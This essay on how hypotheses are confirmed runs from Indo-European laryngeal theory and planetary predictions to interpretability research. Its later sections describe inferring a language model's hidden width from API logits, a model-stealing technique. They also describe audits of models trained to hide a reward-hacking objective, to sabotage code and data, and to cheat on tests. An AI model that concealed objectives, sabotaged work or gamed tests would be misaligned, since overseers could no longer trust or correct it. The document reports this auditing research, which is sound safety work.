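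Deborah Mayo argues that data used to build a theory can also support it, which some philosophers have denied. Her example is the average test score of a class. Someone who calculates the average from the students' scores derives the claim entirely from the data, yet the scores support it as strongly as possible, because a false average would not fit them. For Mayo, the important question is whether the hypothesis would probably have failed the test if it were false.

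John Worrall distinguishes evidence that supports a theory from evidence that only fills in a detail of it, a distinction that is especially useful for Hittite. The wave theory of light does not specify the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp, so physicists calculate it from the pattern of bright and dark bands the light produces. The pattern supports that wavelength, but only for someone who already has reasons to accept the wave theory. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall denies that it matters in itself whether the theory or the evidence came first.

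Laryngeal theory did not specify what each lost sound would become in a new language. Linguists used the Hittite words to decide that h₂ became ḫ and h₁ disappeared. Once they had settled the h₂ rule from a few words, every further ḫ in the right place was a successful prediction. But words without ḫ, such as *ed-*, "eat", support the h₁ rule only if one already accepts that h₁ existed.

### What is a match worth?

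Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence E should change the odds of a hypothesis H:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = P(H) / P(not-H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)

P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The odds after seeing the evidence are the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, P(E | H) / P(E | not H). Evidence is therefore strong when it would be much less probable if the hypothesis were false than if it were true.

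The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a linguist in 1926 thought there was a 10% chance that PIE had a lost consonant that survived as ḫ, which is odds of 1 to 9. The theory predicts where ḫ appears in each of six Hittite words. If the theory is true, each word has only an 80% chance of matching, because languages lose sounds and some proposed cognates may be wrong. Five of the six words match.

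If the theory is false and ḫ appears in the predicted place by chance in 10% of words, the likelihood ratio is

(0.8 / 0.1)⁵ × (0.2 / 0.9) ≈ 7,282

This raises the odds to about 809 to 1, or a probability of 99.9%. But if ḫ is so common that half of all words would match by chance, the likelihood ratio is

(0.8 / 0.5)⁵ × (0.2 / 0.5) ≈ 4.2

and the probability rises only to 32%. With fewer matches, the results are:

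| Words found | Probability if chance matches are rare (10%) | Probability if chance matches are common (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 match, 1 miss | 16% | 7% |
| 3 matches, 1 miss | 93% | 15% |
| 5 matches, 1 miss | 99.9% | 32% |

Researchers can make chance matches more likely without realising it. If a linguist can choose among four possible Latin or Greek relatives for a Hittite word, and each has a 10% chance of matching by accident, the chance that at least one will match is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, so Jonsson was right to insist on close meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example from psychology, in which researchers compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting. With so many pairs, they would probably have found some strong correlations by chance alone.

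The calculation also assumes that chance is the only alternative. Jonsson's proposal that Anatolian speakers borrowed ḫ, mostly in syllables with *a*, would explain many of the same matches. Suppose some rival of this kind has a 1% chance of being true if the laryngeal theory is false, and makes the matches just as likely as the theory does. The likelihood ratio then cannot exceed 100, and the probability of the theory cannot rise above about 92%, however many words match. To raise it further, linguists need evidence that the two hypotheses do not explain equally well, such as the lack of ḫ in *appanzi*, "they seize".

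### The cost of adding entities

A theory that can fit more outcomes gains less from fitting any one of them. One version of the laryngeal theory has both h₂, which Hittite kept, and h₄, which it lost. If only the Hittite word shows which of the two it had, this version provides no basis for giving either outcome more than a 50% chance. Six words have 64 possible patterns of ḫ and no ḫ, so each pattern has a probability of 1 in 64, or 1.6%, under this version. Under the stricter theory in the example, the observed pattern, with ḫ in five particular words and not in the sixth, has a probability of 6.6%. The result therefore favours the stricter theory by about 4 to 1. If only three words had ḫ, the result would favour the looser theory by about the same margin, but that theory would have fitted any other pattern equally well.

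Colin Howson uses a related argument to explain the apparent advantage of prediction. Two theories might each have a 20% chance of being true. The first entails a certain fact. The second has an adjustable part with ten equally likely settings, only one of which entails the fact. The second theory with that setting starts with a probability of 2%, so once the fact is known, it is a tenth as probable as the first theory. The calculation does not depend on which theory was proposed before the fact was known.

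An extra entity may still be worth its cost. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober discuss a formula by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a model will predict new data:

log P(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

Here *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. Adding one parameter improves the score only if it makes the data more than about 2.7 times as probable. Laryngeals are not numerical parameters, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly, but there is a similar trade-off between fit and added complexity. Møller's E removed an unexplained split, whereas h₄ mainly protected a rule from exceptions.

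### Other sounds that turned up later

Linguists have confirmed other reconstructed distinctions in this way. The American linguist Leonard Bloomfield used the comparative method on the Algonquian languages of North America, which lacked the long written records of Greek or Sanskrit. Campbell's *Historical Linguistics* (1998) lists five groups of consonants that Bloomfield reconstructed in the common ancestor of these languages. Three of the groups show the problem he faced (*š* is the *sh* of English *ship*, and *ç* resembles the *ch* of German *ich*).

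| Reconstruction | Fox | Ojibwa | Plains Cree | Menomini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *\*šk* | *šk* | *šk* | *sk* | *sk* |
| *\*hk* | *hk* | *hk* | *hk* | *hk* |
| *\*çk* | *šk* | *šk* | *hk* | *hk* |

The last row looks like *\*šk* in two languages and like *\*hk* in the other two. Bloomfield's evidence for it was essentially one word element meaning "red", which he could have treated as an irregularity. He instead posited a separate cluster in 1925, because if sound change is regular, neither *\*šk* nor *\*hk* could have produced this pattern without a reason. He later learned that another dialect, Swampy Cree, had *htk* in this element, unlike its reflexes of the other four clusters. In *A Note on Sound-Change* (1928), he called the regularity of sound change "a tested hypothesis".

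One word element is weak evidence for a claim about all sound change, but it is good evidence for the separate cluster, since *htk* would be unlikely to appear in exactly that place by coincidence. It does not show how the cluster sounded. Bloomfield's *ç* was a guess, and McCafferty (2018), in *Proto-Algonquian dictionary now available online*, reports that the specialist Ives Goddard has changed *\*çk* to *\*rk*. Evidence from eastern Algonquian languages also led a later linguist to split another of Bloomfield's clusters, *\*xk*, in two.

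Campbell considers a case from the Mayan languages clearer. In one branch, K'ichean, there are two sets of words in which nearly every language has *x*, pronounced like the *ch* of *loch*. Only two languages distinguish the sets. Q'eqchi' has *h* in the second set, and Uspanteko sometimes has a falling tone on the vowel before the *x*. Linguists posited two original sounds and suggested that the second was an *x* made further forward in the mouth. Most of the other Mayan languages compared have *n* or *ng* in the second set, which confirms that there were two sounds. But the proposed pronunciation did not indicate that the second came from a nasal.

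Linear B, the script of the Greek palaces of the second millennium BC, provided a less surprising confirmation. Linguists had reconstructed labiovelars, consonants like *kw*, for early Greek because later Greek has *p*, *t* or *k* where Latin often has *qu*, as in Greek *hepetai* and Latin *sequitur*, "follows". The prediction was fairly safe, because Latin had kept the sound. After Michael Ventris deciphered the script in 1952, scholars found that it had a separate series of signs for these consonants. These signs appear in *-qe*, "and" (later Greek *te*, Latin *-que*), and in *e-qe-ta*, "follower", from the same root as *hepetai*. Scholars relied partly on the reconstruction when they gave the signs the value *q*, so that value is not independent evidence, but the scribes' use of different signs from those for *p*, *t* and *k* is.

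Luwian settled a more contentious question, whether PIE had three series of *k*-like consonants. Brugmann's generation reconstructed three, but most of the descendant languages have merged two of them, and many scholars doubted that all three had existed. As *The Impact of Hittite and Tocharian* recounts, Craig Melchert showed in 1987 that Luwian kept all three apart in some positions. It has *z* in *ziyar*, "lies", *k* in *kiš-*, "comb", and *kw* in *kuiš*, "who".

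### Reconstructing Latin without Latin

Linguists can test their method against a known answer by reconstructing the ancestor of the Romance languages and comparing the result with Latin texts. Campbell compares Italian, Spanish, Portuguese and French and reconstructs *\*kapra*, "goat", where Latin has *capra*. He reconstructs *\*kapo* for "head", but the Latin word is *caput*, and none of the modern forms he compares preserves the final *t*. The method recovers much of the sound system and vocabulary but much less of the grammar, because the modern languages have largely lost the Latin noun cases and many of the verb forms.

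The method can even recover a lost sound from its effects. Hall (1950), in *The Reconstruction of Proto-Romance*, compared Old French with Provençal, the medieval language of southern France. A stressed *a* in Provençal sometimes corresponds to *e* in Old French, as in *ala* and *ele*, "wing", and sometimes to *a*, as in *ardre*, "burn", which is the same in both. The *e* occurs mainly where the Provençal syllable ends in the vowel (*a-la*), whereas the first syllable of *ar-dre* ends in a consonant. *Tal* and *tel*, "such", seem to break this rule, because *tal* ends in a consonant too. Hall therefore supposed that another vowel had once followed the *l*, which would have put the *l* in the next syllable. Latin *tālem* has an *e* in that place.

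The opposite exception was *batre*, "beat", which keeps its *a* in Old French although the syllable seems to end in the vowel. Hall supposed that the *t* had belonged to both syllables, and Latin *battuere* does have a double *t*. By assuming the lost vowel, Hall could reduce the number of reconstructed vowels from twelve to eight, or possibly seven.

But Hall knew Latin, which makes the result less impressive. The argument uses only French and Provençal, but someone who did not know the answer might have tried other explanations first. The mismatches are also hard to score because, as Hall points out, the Romance languages descend from a mixture of spoken dialects from the end of the Roman Republic, not from literary Latin. A reconstruction that differs from the texts may therefore still be right about speech. But this cannot explain the missing noun cases, which Latin speakers certainly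 used. Hall pursued the question in a series of books, the third of which, *Proto-Romance Morphology*, deals with the forms of words.

### What did Hittite overturn?

Hittite also showed that linguists had reconstructed some consonant clusters wrongly. Sanskrit *kṣam-*, "earth", corresponds to Greek *khthōn*, and Sanskrit *ṛkṣa-*, "bear", to Greek *arktos*. Neither *\*ks* nor *\*kt* explained why Sanskrit had an *s*-like sound where Greek had a *t*-like one, so linguists posited a *k*-like consonant followed by *þ*, the *th* of English *thin*. They called these combinations "thorn" clusters, after the name of the letter *þ*. But Hittite has *tēkan*, "earth", with the genitive *taknāš*, and the related language Tocharian has *tkaṃ*. The original word for "earth" had a *t*-like consonant before the *k*-like one, sometimes with a vowel between them, and no *þ*.

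The linguists who proposed the thorn clusters reasoned much as Bloomfield did. They found a correspondence that existing sounds could not explain and posited a new sound, *þ*. They were right that the correspondence needed a separate explanation but wrong to add *þ* to the language. There was already reason to doubt the sound, since PIE had very few fricatives and *þ* occurred only in these clusters. Saussure's A was also a new sound, but it explained vowel length and verb forms in many different roots.

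The grammar of Hittite was a bigger surprise. Scholars expected such an old language to have many inflections, like Sanskrit. Hittite had only two genders, neither of them feminine, and no dual (a set of forms for exactly two things). It also lacked several expected verb categories, including the aorist, the subjunctive and the optative. Its nouns did not have the endings with *bh* that linguists had reconstructed from forms such as Sanskrit *-bhyaḥ* and Latin *-bus*. The Hittite dative plural ended in *-aš*.

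Not all of these absences meant that the reconstruction was wrong. *The Impact of Hittite and Tocharian* attributes the missing dual to loss, because Luwian *īššara*, "hands", seems to preserve an old dual ending. The Hittite command *paḫši*, "protect!", is similar evidence for a lost subjunctive. But the feminine probably developed after Anatolian had separated from the rest of the family, and Jasanoff thinks the *bh*-ending of the dative plural also arose late. When no trace like *īššara* or *paḫši* survives, a form's absence is weak evidence about whether Anatolian lost it or never had it.

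### Neptune and Vulcan

Two inferred planets show that similar reasoning can succeed or fail. By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was not following its calculated path. Urbain Le Verrier assumed that Newton's law of gravity was correct and calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause the deviations. In September 1846 Johann Galle searched from Berlin and found Neptune within one degree of the predicted position. John Couch Adams had independently made similar calculations in England.

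Even this success did not confirm everything in the calculation. Le Verrier put Neptune's average distance from the Sun at about 36 times the Earth's, but it is about 30. His orbit was wrong, although it gave Neptune's direction accurately for the 1840s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers have used the false assumptions behind Neptune's discovery to argue that a successful prediction does not show that every part of a theory is true.

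In 1859 Le Verrier reported that the point where Mercury's orbit comes closest to the Sun was shifting by 38 arcseconds per century more than the known planets could explain (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). He again proposed unseen matter, this time one or more bodies between Mercury and the Sun. A country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, soon reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun, and astronomers named the supposed planet Vulcan. Two observers thought they saw it during an eclipse in 1878, but nobody could confirm the sightings.

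Vulcan did not exist. In 1915 Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity changed the theory of gravity and accounted for the shift, which astronomers now estimated at about 43 arcseconds after revising the earlier figure. Le Verrier had good reason to propose a hidden planet, especially after Neptune, but that earlier success could not rule out a different kind of explanation. Lescarbault's report was weak evidence because observers can easily mistake a sunspot for a planet, so such reports were likely whether or not Vulcan existed. The shift in Mercury's orbit also counts against the idea that evidence must be new. Astronomers had known about it for decades, but it strongly supported relativity because Einstein had not adjusted the theory to produce it.

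### The cases people forget

These examples cannot show how often such inferences succeed, because people remember successes better than failures. A linguist becomes famous when a lost sound they proposed turns up in a newly deciphered language. Most failed proposals drop out of the handbooks, and others are never tested because no relevant evidence turns up. Vulcan is a failure that people still remember, partly because it contrasts so well with Neptune. Saussure's schoolboy theory of fifteen roots would probably be unknown today if he had not gone on to write the *Mémoire*.

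A collection of successful predictions does not show how often such predictions succeed. *On the Role of Proto-Languages* reports a handful of other cases in which a reconstruction made a successful prediction, which its author gathered by asking linguists for examples. A rediscovered dictionary confirmed a reconstructed earlier form of a Hopi suffix. A reconstruction of Old Chinese explained why some words that rhyme in later Chinese do not rhyme in the oldest sources. Evidence from the Ryukyuan languages clarified patterns in Japanese. The author expects that there are many more cases, which may well be true, but the request did not cover predictions that failed.

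Suppose linguists propose 1,000 lost sounds that never existed, and each has a 1% chance of appearing to match new evidence. About ten will seem to be confirmed. If linguists also confirm ten real sounds, about half of the apparent confirmations will be wrong. With more proposals of nonexistent sounds, a larger share would be wrong, but each one would look just as convincing.

Philosophers face the same gap when they ask whether successful theories are usually true. Barnes (2022), in *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation*, cites an argument that nobody knows how often proposed theories are true. Linguists could estimate more fairly how often reconstructions of lost sounds are right by scoring every reconstruction in a complete set made before a discovery. Brugmann's handbook is a good candidate. The last part of its second edition appeared in 1916, a year before Hrozný published his analysis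 of Hittite, so it records what a leading scholar expected without knowing Hittite. The handbook would score well on the Hittite sounds apart from ḫ, but badly on the thorn clusters and some of the grammar.

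## Can hidden properties of a network be inferred from its outputs and then checked?

Interpretability researchers have five main ways to test a hypothesis against evidence that they didn't use to form it and that could have contradicted it. Hittite was this kind of evidence for laryngeal theory.

| Check | What it can confirm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure by the developer | Facts about the design, such as a network's size | What the network learned in training |
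| Known-answer model | That a method can recover a certain kind of structure | Whether the method works where nobody planted the structure |
| Intervention | That changing an input or activation changes the output | How the effect comes about inside the network |
| Separately trained network | That a finding is not an accident of one training run | What the shared structure means |
| Saved stages of training | When a structure appeared | Whether it caused the behaviour that appeared with it |

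A developer's disclosure is the check most like the Hittite evidence, because the fact was settled before the researchers made their guess and they cannot influence it. But developers can disclose only what they know, such as the number of layers and neurons they chose. No design document lists the features that a network learns in training.

A known-answer model is a network built or trained with some structure that its makers know in advance and others must find. Researchers can use it to test a method, much as linguists can test the comparative method by reconstructing the ancestor of the Romance languages and comparing the result with Latin. But success on a known-answer model does not guarantee that the method will be right about other networks, just as success with the Romance languages did not guarantee that linguists were right about PIE.

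Researchers can intervene on a network's input as well as on its activations. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) investigates why the language model Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code. The code defined a function, *randomNum(max, min)*, that picks a random whole number. Despite the parameter names, *randomNum(10, 2)* returns a number from 2 to 11, but the model said the range was 2 to 9. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters *a* and *b*, it got the range wrong in only 1 of 30. This is strong evidence that the names caused the error, but it does not show what they changed inside the network.

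Repeating the analysis on a separately trained network can show whether a finding would still hold if training had gone differently. The check is weaker if both networks learned from the same data or started from the same weights, just as a word that two languages borrowed from a third is poor evidence about their common ancestor.

Developers can save copies of a network as it learns, so researchers can examine its earlier states instead of reconstructing them. Historical linguists have no comparable record of a language's development. If the saved copies show that a proposed mechanism appeared only after the behaviour it is supposed to produce, the proposal is incomplete or wrong.

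### Inferring a network's width from its scores

One property that researchers have inferred from outputs and then confirmed is the width of a language model. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, the model computes a list of *d* numbers, *h*, which has nothing to do with the laryngeals h₁, h₂ and h₃. It then multiplies *h* by a matrix *W* to give every token in its vocabulary a score:

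z = Wh

The hidden dimension, *d*, is much smaller than the vocabulary. The original LLaMA models, for example, score 32,000 tokens using between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers. The scores therefore cannot all vary freely, and someone who sees enough of them can work out *d* without seeing *W* or *h*.

In a toy model with *d* = 2 and a five-word vocabulary, each word has a row of two numbers in *W*, and its score is the dot product of that row with *h*.

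| Word | Row of W | Score when h = (1, 2) | Score when h = (3, 1) | Score when h = (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| fish | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| bird | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| cow | (1, 2) | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Someone who saw only the scores could notice that the last column is the sum of the two before it. The columns add up this way because (4, 3) is the sum of (1, 2) and (3, 1). Any other *h* is also a mixture of (1, 2) and (3, 1), so its scores are the same mixture of their columns. If the five scores could vary freely, it would take five columns before every new one had to be a mixture of the earlier ones. The observer can also predict, for example, that the score for *fish* on a new prompt will always be the score for *cat* plus the score for *dog*.

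The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that one can choose so that none is a mixture of the others. If *Z* is a matrix of many outputs, with one column for each prompt, and *H* contains the corresponding lists *h*, then

Z = WH

and rank(Z) ≤ d, because every column of *Z* is a mixture of the *d* columns of *W*. The rank equals *d* if the columns of *W* are independent and the prompts produce enough variety to use every dimension of *h*. Otherwise it is too low. Computers also round their numbers, so real outputs are never exact mixtures. Researchers therefore calculate how much the outputs vary in each direction and look for the point where the variation suddenly drops to almost nothing.

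This resembles Saussure's inference because a narrow layer that outsiders can't see would explain an unexpected regularity in the scores. But a theorem connects the regularity to the layer, whereas Saussure had to argue from a limited number of words that his lost sounds were the best explanation.

### Which sizes did a developer confirm?

Two groups applied the argument to commercial models. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tested it on six open models and then, with OpenAI's permission, on five of the company's own. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, tested it on several open Pythia models, where it gave the correct sizes, and then on a version of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo that the first group had not tested. The table gives the results for the commercial models and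 the six open models.

| Model | Inferred d | Actual d | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 757 | 768 | Already public |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,599 | 1,600 | Already public |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,047 | 2,048 | Already public |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | Already public |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | Already public |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 | Already public |
| ada | 1,024 | 1,024 | OpenAI |
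| babbage | 2,048 | 2,048 | OpenAI |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1,536 | OpenAI |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | Withheld | OpenAI, without publishing the numbers |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | 4,600–4,650, adjusted to 4,096 | Unknown | Nobody |

OpenAI told Carlini and colleagues that all five of their values were exactly right. The company had never publicly confirmed these sizes, so the researchers could not have chosen a method to fit published answers, although one of them worked at OpenAI. This confirmation is at least as clean as the one from Hittite, and much more precise. At OpenAI's request, the researchers did not publish the two gpt-3.5-turbo values, so others have to trust that those were correct.

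The error for GPT-2 Small showed what the method measures. The model was designed with 768 dimensions, but at normal numerical precision its activations vary in only 757 directions. At higher precision they vary in all 768, though about a dozen are much weaker than the rest. The method had therefore measured how many dimensions the model effectively uses, which usually matches the number its designers chose. If the model had been closed, researchers would have had little reason to question the figure of 757.

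The inference also assumes that the developer has not disguised the model. As a possible defence, Carlini and colleagues added random dimensions to GPT-2 Small before the final step, so someone who saw only the outputs would have wrongly inferred that the original model's *d* was 1,024.

Finlayson and colleagues' figure for gpt-3.5-turbo is much less certain. They measured a value between 4,600 and 4,650 but guessed 4,096 because developers often choose powers of two. They suggested that corrupted outputs had inflated the result, since a corrupted output is not a mixture of the others and adds to the rank. About 500 such outputs would account for the difference. This is possible, but they did not identify the corrupted outputs, and the convention is weak evidence because neither the confirmed value for babbage-002 (1,536) nor the value for GPT-2 XL (1,600) is a power of two. Their estimate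 of about 7 billion active parameters depends on the same guess.

OpenAI and Google have since restricted the information available to outsiders. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, studied how much outsiders can still infer from only the probability of each token the model produces. For 32 open models of known size, the estimates of *d* were off by 23% on average. They were exactly right for 4 models and within 10% for 12. A 23% error is nearly as large as the difference between 4,096 and 5,120, the widths of two LLaMA models.

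Some of the larger errors probably arose because the researchers had too few outputs. For Llama-3.1-8B, the outputs did not vary in enough directions to reveal all 4,096 dimensions, so the method could only give a lower bound. The researchers also rounded their estimates to multiples of 128, which is reasonable given how developers choose sizes but makes exact matches easier. They used response times to estimate the number of layers and total parameters, with average errors of around 50% for models with at least 3 billion parameters. All the tested models were open, so the study provides no new confirmation for a commercial model.

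### The same scores from different coordinates

Knowing *d* reveals how many coordinates *h* has, but not what they mean. Let *R* be any invertible matrix, meaning that another matrix, R⁻¹, undoes its effect. Then

Wh = (WR)(R⁻¹h)

so a model with WR in place of *W* and R⁻¹h in place of *h* produces exactly the same scores. In the toy model, suppose R⁻¹ subtracts the second coordinate of *h* from the first. The list (1, 2) becomes (−1, 2). *R* makes the opposite adjustment to *W*, which changes the row for *cow* from (1, 2) to (1, 3). The score for *cow* stays the same:

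(1 × 1) + (2 × 2) = 5

(1 × −1) + (3 × 2) = 5

In the original model, the first coordinate of *h* equals the score for *cat*, so a researcher might call it the "cat" feature. In the new model, the first coordinate is the score for *cat* minus the score for *dog*. Both models give the same scores for every prompt, so their outputs can't show which coordinates a model uses.

For a real language model, the argument works only if the earlier layers could have produced R⁻¹h instead of *h*. Carlini and colleagues prove that they could, because one can change the coordinates of everything the blocks write to the residual stream and adjust the weights they read with to compensate. Most models also rescale the residual stream before each block, and an arbitrary *R* would interfere with this, so for these models the proof allows only matrices that preserve lengths, such as rotations. This still leaves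 roughly 2 million numbers undetermined for a model the size of babbage.

Some properties of *W* are unaffected by the ambiguity. In both versions of the toy model, the *fish* score equals the *cat* score plus the *dog* score. Carlini and colleagues recovered *W* for ada and babbage, apart from the choice of coordinates. After they aligned the recovered matrices with the real ones as closely as possible, the typical difference was less than 0.001. They needed the real weights for the alignment, because the outputs alone do not determine it.

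Saussure's A had a similar status, since any sound with the same effects would have fitted his evidence equally well.

Outputs can also identify which saved copy of a model produced them. Finlayson and colleagues took an output from a copy of Pythia-70m saved at training step 120,000 and tried to express it as a mixture of outputs from each of several models. This worked for the copy that had produced it, but not for the copies saved just before and after, or for similar models. All the copies of Pythia-70m have the same *d*, so the test detects a change in the weights that *d* alone would not reveal, though it does not show how the change affected the model's behaviour.

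### Finding a planted objective

A developer can look up a model's width but may not know whether the model has learned to pursue an objective that it conceals. Researchers have therefore planted objectives in models themselves, so that the correct answer is known. In VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said the company wanted to study hidden objectives in the lab before they became a serious problem in practice.

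Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known experiment of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the method. One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in its reward model, the system that scores its answers during training. The planted objective was to get high scores from the reward model, even where its biases favoured worse answers. The team also trained the language model not to reveal this objective. Other teams, who did not know the objective, then examined the language model with behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data.

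Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four auditing teams found the objective. Sparse autoencoders helped some of them by revealing which features were active. But according to the Google DeepMind paper, success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without this access failed. Since the experimenters had planted the objective through training, an auditor who found the right samples could nearly read the objective from them. The result is therefore better evidence that auditors can find a hidden objective with access to training data than that they can infer one from the network alone. With only four teams, it is also hard to tell how much each kind of access contributed.

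Unlike human auditors, AI agents can repeat the game without remembering the answer. In Anthropic's 2025 paper *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent with chat, data and interpretability tools solved the same game 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were the most important for winning. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agents, so success rates on a new game may be lower.

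### How often do auditors succeed?

*AuditBench* gave auditors a much wider range of targets. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as constant flattery, are obvious in ordinary conversation, while others appear only in certain contexts, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The team planted each behaviour once with example conversations and once with documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method, which made 56 models in total.

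An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it could make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used another language model to write many varied text openings, which the target continued without the usual chat format, so it needed no access to the target's activations.

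The success rate depended strongly on how the researchers trained the target. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3% for models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, and 22.2% for models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. Tools that inspect or change activations raised the average for the easiest group from 40.2% to 46.9%, but slightly reduced success on models with the stronger training.

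In one case, sparse autoencoders clearly helped the agent find a scepticism about AI regulation that had been planted in some models. The agent found it in 1 of 16 runs by chat alone, and in 8 when it used features related to AI governance to guide its questions. Two of the prompting tools each led to 15 successes, though, so this does not show that the behaviour could be detected only from inside the model. In another case, the autoencoder gave the agent relevant evidence by showing features for competitive programming problems, but the agent did not form the hypothesis that the model cheated by writing programs that only worked for the expected test cases.

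These figures also need a baseline. Ten guesses are more likely than one to include an accidental match. Every target also had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure how often an auditor would report a hidden behaviour in a model without one.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, did include such models. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or making harmful changes to code, and mixed them with two versions that had no such training. Given two hours and an automated agent's reports and transcripts, a human auditor classified all five correctly. Random guessing would achieve this about 3% of the time, so the result is meaningful evidence, though from a small test. However, the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide the sabotage, and the auditor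 could identify only one of them from the agent's summaries and scores. The auditor found the other two by reading transcripts that the agent had scored highly for concerning behaviour.

A known-answer model is useful only if it has the planted property. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 *AuditBench* models based on Qwen3-14B, a smaller model than Llama. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model. Only 7 passed, and the paper's auditing method then worked on all of them. Sheshadri and colleagues had checked that all their Llama models showed the planted behaviours more than the original Llama model did, so the failures do not invalidate the main results. But an auditor who finds nothing in one of the six Qwen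 models that failed may not have missed anything.

### Do planted objectives resemble unplanned ones?

A planted behaviour usually comes from a short period of extra training on one narrow subject. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether such training makes the behaviour unusually easy to find. They gave small language models three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. If detection depended only on behaviour, the training method should have made little difference.

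How a model learned its quirk made a large difference to how often the quirk was identified. The team used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles identified the quirk in an average of 41.1% of tests when models had learned it directly, and 16.3% when models had learned it by imitating the outputs of another quirky model. The average was 10.8% for a more realistic method, which changed the data in one of the model's original training stages instead of adding a narrow stage at the end.

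Szablewski and colleagues retrained the cake models with the data in two other orders and got similar results, so chance in training probably does not explain the differences. But when they started from a different base model, the training methods that produced the most detectable quirks sometimes changed. The tools worked best when researchers could compare the quirky model with a version from before it had the quirk. Auditors of a real model may have no such version, because an unplanned objective could develop gradually throughout training.

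Researchers can try to make models with planted behaviours more realistic. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes judging these models on several measures of realism as well as on whether they show the intended behaviour. In its medical question-answering models, these measures correlated with how easy the models were to audit. But the paper warns that the measures are only proxies, which researchers could optimise for without making the models more realistic.

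Karvonen and colleagues studied unexpected behaviours that they had not planted in the models. They had an AI agent look for these in responses to ordinary prompts, as in the *randomNum* example, and test possible causes by editing the prompts. Another agent then predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It could read the original conversation and, in some conditions, use activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. None of these three tools improved its predictions, although all had helped auditors find planted behaviours in earlier work.

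Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours leave an anomaly in the activations. If a model has a secret word, for example, a tool may show that the word is active when nothing in the prompt mentions it. Something in the prompt, such as the name *max*, usually causes an ordinary mistake, so finding it in the activations is not surprising. An auditor needs to know that it caused the mistake, and the tools rarely showed this. Where an edit did change the behaviour, the tool that describes activations in words explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the claims.

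Despite this result, the tools might still find an unplanned objective. Predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from discovering a hidden goal, and the agent could only read activations, not change them. An unplanned objective might also influence many conversations, as a planted one does, rather than depend on one detail of a prompt. But it would probably not come from the narrow training that seems to make planted behaviours easy to detect, so success on current benchmarks is weak evidence that auditors would find it.

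The tools are most useful for questions that no other method can answer, but their answers to these questions are also the hardest to check. Anthropic has used them to investigate whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 recognised, without saying so, that they were being tested. The results can't be compared with a known answer, and Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic presented most of its examples with caveats about how far to trust them.

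## Have internal structures been predicted before anyone looked for them?

Researchers have sometimes predicted a structure inside a network before examining its activations. In the clearest case, they used a mathematical theory to calculate a geometric figure and then looked for it in a small language model. In another, they expected a network trained on moves from the board game Othello to represent the state of the board. The network did represent it, but in a different form from the one they first proposed.

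### A figure calculated in advance

A hidden Markov model is a random process that produces a sequence of tokens while moving between states that an observer can't see. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) used one named Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step the process has a 90% chance of staying in its current state and a 5% chance of moving to each of the others. It then produces a token, most likely A in state 1, B in state 2 and C in state 3. The most likely token has a probability of 85%, and the other two have 7.5% each.

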